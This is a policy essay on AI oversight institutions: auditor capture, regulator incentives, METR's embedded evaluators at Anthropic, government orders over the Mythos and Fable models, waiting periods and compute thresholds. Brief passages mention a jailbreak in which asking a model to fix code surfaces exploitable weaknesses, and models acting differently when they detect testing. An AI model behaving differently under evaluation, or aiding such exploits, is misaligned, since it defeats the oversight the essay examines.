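SB 813 comes closest to a regulatory market, because the state decides which private bodies may do the work. An early version of the bill, from 2025, also gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage, much as Ball proposed. Under the Illinois law and the White House Accord, developers find their own auditors.

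An auditor that depends on its client for future fees has a reason to overlook problems. A company that hires its own auditor can legally reward it by renewing the contract, without the wasteful, indirect favours in Laffont and Tirole's model. Competition can make this worse, because if one auditor is lenient, companies will move to it and the others will lose business until they become lenient too.

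### The experiment in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting kinds of industrial plant must have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's Pollution Control Board. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy by changing this system for some of the plants, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

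The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The researchers, working with the Board, picked 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers visited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as a back-check. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks.

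Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful about the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from replacing dishonest people with honest ones.

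In response, the plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, a modest average reduction across several air and water pollutants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the Board once it knew their real emissions. An honest audit of an AI company would have less effect in a state where no agency could act on it.

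Duflo and her colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would achieve alone. Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, so it adopts neither random assignment nor central payment. California restricts who may be an auditor through designation and a register, but it does not assign auditors to companies. California officials could use their power to oversee verifiers to carry out something like back-checks, by repeating some of the tests. Reading the verifiers' reports would not be enough, because the false reports in Gujarat looked fine on paper.

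Random assignment is harder in an industry where few organisations have the skills to audit and each would learn secrets that competitors want. But it does not need many auditors. If three qualified organisations drew lots every year for six companies, an auditor that failed a company would have the same chance of future work as one that passed it. A levy on the companies could pay all three auditors.

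Two teams that test the same AI model may honestly disagree, so back-checks are harder to interpret than they are for a chimney, where two engineers should get nearly the same measurement. A regulator could instead plant a fault in a model, give the model to auditors and see who finds it.

### Who should pay the private regulator, and for what

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare ways for a government to pay private regulators. Each regulator in the model decides whether to invest in good tools. Without them, it never catches unsafe companies. AI companies see the regulator's choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely or skip precautions to get ahead of competitors. Over time, companies and regulators copy whatever has worked well for others.

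A flat fee doesn't encourage regulators to invest in good tools, because a regulator without them receives the same fee and has lower costs. An alternative is what Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive, which pays a regulator only when it catches a company behaving unsafely. But companies will behave safely if they see that the regulator is well equipped, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. It then has no reason to maintain its tools, and once it stops, the companies can skip precautions again.

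Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives". The government pays every regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. Suppose good tools cost $1 million, the government's payment is $3 million, and companies behave safely only when their regulator has good tools. The regulator's profit would be:

| Payment scheme | With good tools | Without good tools |
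|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $2 million | $3 million |
| Bounty | –$1 million | $0 |
| Vigilant | $2 million | $0 |

Only the vigilant scheme makes the good tools worth buying. The zero in its last column, however, assumes that the government discovers every failure. If it discovers a share *q* of them, a regulator without good tools expects to keep (1 – *q*) of the payment *g*. Good tools, at a cost of *c*, are then worth buying only if

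*g* × *q* > *c*

If the government discovers 20% of failures, the badly equipped regulator has an expected payoff of $2.4 million, more than the well-equipped one. To reverse this, the government would have to raise the payment above $5 million or get better at finding failures. A government that set up a regulatory market because it had no experts of its own would struggle to get better at finding failures. Bova and colleagues themselves say the scheme needs a government with a strong capacity to monitor the industry.

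The scheme also fails if even good tools catch too few unsafe companies to deter the rest. When the real risks are low, large payments also do harm, because they make regulators stricter, which mostly slows down harmless work.

The model assumes more favorable conditions than the real market in two ways. It matches each company with a regulator, so no company can look for a lenient one. Companies' ability to do this was the main fault in Gujarat. The model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, while only six companies signed the White House Accord. With so few customers, losing one could ruin a private regulator.

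### Evaluators with desks and badges

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies institute "embedded evaluators with employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to admitting them even if its competitors did not. He named METR as a suitable organisation. Anthropic has compared these evaluators to the examiners that bank regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself.

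Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that, under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, the company cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic can remove material in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, but METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

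David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, rejected the idea that METR could be a neutral inspector. "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," he wrote, as quoted in a Townhall column by Erick Erickson. He had made a broader version of the charge a year earlier, when he accused Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed their warnings.

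METR replies to part of this on its website, where it says it "has not accepted funding from AI companies" and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does use the companies' models for free, in large amounts. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot remove. On its *Featured Research* page, METR adds that it "does not accept compensation" for assessing risks. It is also not short of money. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

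METR's rule on donations covers the companies' employees but not their investors, who were the subject of half of Sacks's complaint. METR lists as supporters Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and donors acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs much of Jaan Tallinn's giving. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Schmidt as a participant. Sacks is therefore right that METR's donors overlap with Anthropic's investors.

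Some of his allies claim more than this. Erickson claims in his column that Dustin Moskovitz led that funding round, but Moskovitz only took part in it. Erickson says Anthropic's model Claude wrote nearly all of the column. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund METR through two foundations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Protos did not check the claim, and the chief executive of Coefficient Giving denied that the shares went to his organisation. METR does not list either foundation among its supporters, but its list is incomplete.

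METR is also linked to AI companies through its staff. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes that METR has employed people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Banning such hires would deprive METR of expertise, as it would a regulator. Their careers are a reason to have a second evaluator look at the same evidence, but they do not show that METR has softened a finding.

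Critical findings would not fully answer Sacks either, because he thinks Anthropic profits from fear of AI, so an alarming report about its models could still serve its interests. A better test is whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than it treats Anthropic's competitors, but outsiders will find that hard to judge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but the evaluators tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

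The same report contains better evidence of dependence than the donor lists do. METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It had let each company withdraw from the exercise without any public notice, and it had been reluctant to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". METR listed this practice among the ways its need for good relations had affected its work, though any careful author might drop such a claim. Just as a strict auditor in Gujarat risked losing its fee, METR risks losing its access to companies, which donations cannot replace.

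### What the evaluators have reported

METR has published several assessments of Anthropic since the dispute began. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report and was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

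METR spent eleven weeks investigating how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, with access to internal data and staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, published the same day, reports METR's main estimate, that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR wrote that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", though METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely.

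Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, but a company with something to hide could say the same. Only someone who has seen the redacted material can judge whether the reason is genuine, so there is a case for letting a government official or a second evaluator see it. McCandlish also said the investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so it is not a test of the October terms.

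METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that day. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to volunteer this, unless Sacks is right that alarm suits Anthropic. The finding had no automatic legal consequence, whereas a bad reading in Gujarat went to a Board that could punish the plant.

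Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. Mikita Balesni, one of the two, says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

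The law Amodei wants could protect employees who answer evaluators' questions and stop a company from ending evaluators' access after a bad report. But if companies still chose the evaluators, a group that wanted to be invited again would have the same reason to be tactful that METR had in the spring.

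## Officials who serve themselves or their political superiors

Government inspectors do not rely on companies to hire them again, as private auditors and evaluators do. But even when no company has asked for it, their decisions can go against the public interest because they want to protect their careers or because the politicians above them want to win elections.

### What officials want

The economist William Niskanen, who had worked at the US Defense Department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that officials want a larger budget. Pay, rank, power and patronage tend to grow with an agency's budget, so its head will ask for as much as the legislature will accept. The legislature finds it hard to refuse, because the agency is usually the only supplier of its service and the only one that knows what the service costs.

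Suppose a legislature values the first inspection of an AI company each year at $100,000 and each further inspection at $1,000 less than the one before. Every inspection costs $60,000. The legislature should buy about 40, because any more would be worth less than they cost. Those 40 are worth about $3.2 million and cost $2.4 million, a gain of about $800,000. An agency that hides its costs can offer 80 inspections for $4.8 million, take it or leave it. The 80 are worth about $4.8 million, so the legislature loses nothing by accepting, but the extra inspections wipe out the gain. When values fall steadily and costs stay constant, as they do here, Niskanen's agency ends up twice as large as it should be.

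Gary Miller and Terry Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that a legislature can also withhold information. If it asks the agency for a price per inspection before revealing how many inspections it wants, the agency can no longer design a package that uses up all the gain from them.

The evidence also counted against Niskanen's account of motives. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989), found that working for a growing agency raised a US federal employee's salary very little. André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected studies from several countries in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991). Officials usually asked for more money, but there was much less evidence that they gained personally when they got it. In the same book, Niskanen gave up the claim that officials maximise the total budget.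 He now thought they cared about the discretionary part, the money left over after they had delivered what the legislature expected.

Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior British civil servants would rather run a small office close to ministers than a large one full of routine work. This would explain why they resisted so little when the government moved much of their staff into separate agencies in the 1980s.

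James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency leaders value autonomy more than money. He called the staff's shared sense of their job a mission, and said leaders avoid tasks that would blur it or attract rivals and critics. J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years because he feared the work would corrupt his agents, even though it would have brought the bureau more staff and money. An AI regulator that behaved this way might be thorough about biological weapons, which its scientists understood, but find reasons to leave the risk of losing control of AI systems to somebody else.

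Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains officials' behaviour by their concern for what particular audiences think of them. In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, and her refusal to approve it strengthened the agency's reputation and legal powers. Concern for reputation can also speed up approval. In an earlier study, Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had wealthy patient groups and more newspaper coverage. On this account, an AI regulator's behaviour will depend on which audiences are watching it and what they think of it.

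A dispute from the spring of 2026 fits more than one of these accounts. Zvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* describes the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies fighting over who should control access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. Niskanen would look for a budget motive in such a fight, and Wilson for an agency's desire to control its own work. Each side may also have sincerely believed it would do the job better.

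### Blame and the approval decision

Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians work harder to avoid blame than to earn credit. Officials who approve products have the same incentive, because mistaken approvals are more visible than mistaken refusals.

Critics have long complained that this makes the FDA and the US nuclear regulator too slow. David Sacks makes the same complaint about the proposed FINRA for AI. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him in August calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for tests while China won the race, and pointed out that the FDA and the aviation regulator take years to approve new products.

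Whether blame makes officials too cautious depends on how bad the disaster would be. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a model that turns out to be safe, *L* the harm if it causes a disaster, and *p* the chance of a disaster. Approval brings an expected benefit of (1 – *p*) × *B* and an expected harm of *p* × *L*, so the regulator should approve when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The official who decides may follow a different rule. Suppose she expects 99 times as much blame for a disaster as for a delay. Her own limit is then 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, however much the disaster would harm everyone else. The table uses invented numbers, with *B* set at 1.

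| Harm from a disaster (*L*) | Right limit | The official's limit | Her mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 1% | Refuses too much |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | None |
| 10,000 | About 0.01% | 1% | Approves too much |

In the first row, a model with a 5% chance of disaster has an expected benefit of 0.95 and an expected harm of 0.45, so it should go on sale, but she refuses it. In the last row, a model with a 0.5% chance of disaster has an expected benefit of about 1 and an expected harm of 50, yet she approves it.

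Her limit stays at 1% because the blame she faces stops growing long before the harm does. She can lose her job only once, and after a disaster that killed most of humanity, nobody would be left to investigate her. She would be among the victims, which gives her a reason to be careful, but she would set the right limit only if she cared about the disaster 10,000 times as much as about the delay. The complaint about drug regulators therefore doesn't automatically apply to a regulator of superintelligence, whose officials could be just as afraid of blame and still be too lax.

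The complaint is not even true of all drugs. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked what standard of proof would do patients the most good. They found that the usual standard was much too strict for the deadliest diseases without good treatments, but slightly too lenient for some milder diseases.

*B* should measure only the value of having the model sooner, because a refusal usually only delays a benefit, while the harm from extinction would be permanent. People who think superintelligence would be enormously beneficial will still object to setting *B* at 1. If *B* were 1,000, the right limit in the last row would rise to about 9%, and the official would again be too cautious.

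Sacks's point about China affects how much harm a refusal would prevent. If a Chinese company would soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, an American refusal might prevent only one disaster in a hundred. The harm in the calculation would then fall from 10,000 to 100, and the right limit would rise to about 1%, which is already the official's limit. The limit would rise that far only if the disaster would reach the United States but the benefits of the Chinese model would not. If Americans would get those benefits too, they would also lose less by refusing their own company's model, and the limit would hardly change.

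The 99 can change as well. An official whose superiors treat a delay as seriously as a disaster has a limit of 50%.

### When politicians give the orders

Voters elect politicians partly to direct agencies, so political direction is not a failure in itself. A president who thinks AI rules are too strict may order an agency to loosen them within the law, and voters can judge the result. Political direction becomes a failure when a superior uses the agency's powers for a purpose the law doesn't allow, such as punishing a critic. The test is whether the government would have treated another company the same way on the same facts. This test gives different results for two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026.

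In February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Fukuyama explains in Persuasion that the Pentagon and its contractors would then risk legal liability if they used the company's models. The dispute was over Anthropic's terms, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations.

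That is a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, but a weaker one for a designation that also reached the Pentagon's contractors and that officials normally use against suppliers who might sabotage equipment. Hegseth also complained that the company was too "woke", and Fukuyama regards the action as political punishment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* mentions reports from June that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. The agency is part of the Defense Department, so it is hard to believe that the department feared sabotage. In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation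 under another statute while it considered the case.

The second action had a stronger security argument. Anthropic had limited Mythos to a handful of organisations in April because it was so good at breaking into computers. Fukuyama quotes Senator Mark Warner, who later told a Senate committee that, according to the head of the NSA, the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Experts have since qualified this account, but Fukuyama thinks serious people with serious concerns in the national security agencies drove the change in policy.

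Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House at first only asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. It was concerned that the model might fall into the wrong hands, and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both new customers and the government. The second concern was about protecting the government's own access rather than the public. No law gave the White House the power to insist, so Anthropic could have ignored the request, at the risk of making a bad relationship worse. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

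On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order under export-control law. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic had to cut off every foreign national from Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards that was on general sale. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for everyone.

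The administration said that someone had found a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable. Zvi writes in *AI #173* that officials had learned of it from Amazon and telephoned Amodei, who they felt did not take the problem seriously enough. Zvi says the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to fix a piece of code. To fix a weakness the model has to find it, and an attacker can then exploit what it found. But he adds that GPT-5.5 and an older Anthropic model easily found the same weaknesses in the demonstration. A group of security experts organised by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, similarly said in an open letter that models like Mythos were good at this work but not uniquely good. Stamos also told Hendrix that Anthropic had partly caused the trouble by exaggerating how far ahead Mythos was.

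If the critics are right about the demonstration, the order was probably a technocratic error. Officials could have learned within a day that other models found the same weaknesses. Spite is a less likely explanation than it was in February, because the White House also pressed OpenAI, a competitor, to limit its next model.

The way the order ended is a problem even if the order was sound. The administration had said that Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, which Zvi considered impossible without removing the model's ability to write secure code. Informal talks ended the restriction within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this way of governing "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary rules. It is faster, and speed would matter if a model could open classified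 systems within hours. But other developers can't learn from a private settlement what they must do to avoid the same treatment. Their safest course is to stay on good terms with the White House, which may discourage them from reporting bad news about their own models or criticising government policy.

### A waiting period that an agency can extend

Amodei wants Congress to give an agency more power over his industry, even after the events of February and June. In his November proposals, the waiting period leaves officials the most discretion. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors.

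Developers would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a new frontier model to improve future models, if it was significantly more capable than earlier ones. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed article, quotes that figure from the essay. An agency could then lengthen the wait substantially. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the company regards as an experiment, not a permanent commitment.

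Without extensions, the clause might not do much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were this short because researchers kept using the best model they were already allowed to use, which was only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström is scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Even if all work stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

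These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will develop. But if they are roughly right, the initial wait would prevent few disasters and delay little useful research. Most of the good or harm would come from the power to extend the wait.

Freedom Bunker's report on the essay says that the power to extend the waiting period would belong to "a qualified agency". Amodei names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to hold a separate power to block dangerous models. CAISI has technical staff, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. If CAISI also controlled the waiting period, a commerce secretary who wanted to hurt a company could pressure it to prolong that company's wait.

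The damage could be large because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 January and company B finishes an equally good one 60 days later, on 2 March. If both must wait 60 days, A can use its model from 2 March and B from 1 May, so A keeps its lead. If an official extends only A's wait by 60 days, the lead disappears. The wording of the law could have the same effect even if no official intervened. If only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, as in Anthropic's version, B can also use its model from 2 March because it only matches A's.

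Neither Hot Air's nor Freedom Bunker's account of the clause mentions a standard of proof for an extension or a limit on its length. An official who fears blame could always truthfully say that the science is uncertain. A useful standard would require a finding about the particular model, such as that it behaved differently when it could tell it was being tested, or that evaluators did not get the access they needed. Officials would also have to decide what counts as exempt safety work. That could be difficult, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant.

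Amodei's September essay suggests one way the wait could end. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a system of checkpoints, in which a model that reached a certain level of capability could go further only with evidence of specific safety properties. If the wait worked this way, it would end when the company produced the evidence, so the company would gain by doing the work quickly. But if nobody knew how to produce such evidence for a very capable model, the wait would become a ban. Legislators should decide in advance whether they want a ban in that case, because otherwise an official will make the decision by repeatedly extending the wait.

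The law also has to say what happens if the agency does nothing. An understaffed agency will let every model through if the waiting period ends automatically, and block every model if the wait lasts until the agency approves. Officials find inaction easier to defend than a wrong decision, so whichever outcome requires no action will happen more often than it should. Weighing the harm of wrongly approving a model against the harm of wrongly refusing it suggests automatic release where the worst plausible harm is modest and automatic refusal where it could be catastrophic.

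### Checks on the officials

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's whole plan on these grounds. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that the plan depends entirely on the regulator, yet Amodei writes at length about making AI systems behave well and says nothing about ensuring the same of the officials who could shut those systems down.

He is right that the proposals describe the companies' duties in far more detail than the regulator's. But according to Hot Air's summary, Amodei does propose one check on the officials, which is to make the power to block a model subject to a defined administrative process. How useful that process would be depends on its details, and other regulators have already tried the main options.

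When an agency has to publish its reasons, courts and critics can check them against the facts. The Commerce Department said it wanted to ask about citizenship in the census to help enforce voting rights law. In 2019 the Supreme Court compared this explanation with the department's own records, found it contrived and sent the decision back. If an AI regulator had to give written reasons for each extension, a company could make the same comparison, and the reasons would also show whether the regulator had treated a competitor's similar model differently.

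This protection depends on which law the government uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary court review of agency action. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, it therefore avoided much of the scrutiny that a law written for AI would probably have brought.

Deadlines make it harder for officials to avoid blame by waiting. Since 1992 the FDA has had target dates for its decisions on new drugs, and reviews have become much faster. But Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff reanalysed the data and disputed the result. If it is correct, some reviewers rushed to finish, which would be far more dangerous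 with a model that could cause a catastrophe than with most products. An AI regulator could instead be required to give new reasons every 30 days for extending a review, or the extension would lapse. Officials would then have to keep defending a delay without having to approve a model they hadn't finished testing.

Courts can enforce both requirements, sometimes quickly. Judge Lin blocked the supply-chain designation within about a month. But judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and few could tell whether a model's chance of causing a disaster was 1% or 0.01%.

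Court review also protects companies better than it protects the public. A company waiting for approval can afford to sue and can show a judge what the delay costs it. Someone who fears that an agency has approved a dangerous model would struggle to prove a personal injury before any disaster happened. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have also usually refused to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Officials who expect lawsuits only from companies have another reason to approve a model.

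A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in the autumn would increase this imbalance. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the draft would give an evaluator 72 hours to report an impending disaster to the Commerce Department, which would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington. The judge would decide whether to halt the release. Requiring a judge's approval would have been a good defence against an order like the one in June. But no other federal department could order a halt, so a commerce secretary who did not want to act could leave a dangerous model on sale without having to justify that to a judge. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

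The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Zvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2* that an under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary would enforce it, that CAISI would have no part in enforcement, and that the states would permanently lose the power to act in place of federal officials. Nobody else could enforce the law if the under secretary had no interest in doing so.

Congress could correct the imbalance by requiring the department to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and by letting someone outside the department challenge those decisions. State attorneys general could do this, because they have lawyers and do not work for the president. But most are elected, and some would bring cases to win votes, so a judge would still have to decide whether the evidence justified stopping the model.

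## Mistaken thresholds for training runs

Even an honest, independent official has to decide which AI models to examine. Developers publish far more models than any agency could test, and most could not do serious harm. The official also has to choose early, because thieves could steal a model, or its developer could misuse it, before the public has heard of it. The official therefore needs something to measure before the model exists.

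Lawmakers in Europe and the United States based their thresholds on training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) give a full account of its advantages in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips, so the developer has to plan it and can say in advance how much compute it will use. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. At 2024 prices, 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. A developer might lower its model's score on a test without making the model less capable, but if it cuts compute and keeps the same methods, it gets a weaker model.

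However, compute is only loosely connected to danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction usually brings more abilities, and more abilities usually allow more harm, but every step has exceptions. If the correlation at each step were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with danger, the correlation between the two would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

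### Where the lines stand

| Law | Compute threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about the run, its security and the results of safety tests | Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft | In force |
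| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Much the same as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies the Act's stricter duties to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users and the quality of the training data. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into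 Force*.

California and New York combine the threshold with a test of company size and place their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complained that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP rather than another number. People who want an international treaty have not agreed on a number either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would have states ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest.

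The American order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP may never have covered a released model. The first model above it in the research organisation Epoch AI's database is Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump rescinded the order. While the order was in force, however, companies did have to report planned training runs of that size.

### A strong model below every line

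In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. It has 671 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a word or piece of a word. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the computer works out how to correct it. The total is therefore roughly

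6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. The estimate leaves out failed runs and smaller experiments, but these would have to more than double the total for V3 to reach even 10^25.

DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, then five months old, on most tests with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Meta model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25. A month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with further training, which came close to OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming.

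The European threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, but it would have missed V3, which came close. This does not prove that V3 was dangerous, so the lack of review was not necessarily a false approval. The Commission could have designated V3 anyway, but someone would first have had to notice the model and then apply criteria that remain vague. In 2026 the Commission gave low priority to the rules that would clarify these criteria, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

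### Ability without a bigger run

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, used to take nearly all of a model's training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually added about 1%. They advised regulators not to count fine-tuning because it used little compute, developers repeated it constantly, and the research on how ability grows with compute covered only pre-training. They did not expect later improvements to make a model as capable as one several generations newer.

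Reasoning models have since cast doubt on that expectation. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers make such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to right answers. DeepSeek reported that turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, about 5% of what it had reported for V3 itself.

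The laws are meant to count this work. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the computation that produces artificial training data, and California's definition includes reinforcement learning. But adding 5% to V3's total raises it only to about 3.5 × 10^24, even though a small amount of compute used this way can add more ability than a large amount of extra pre-training.

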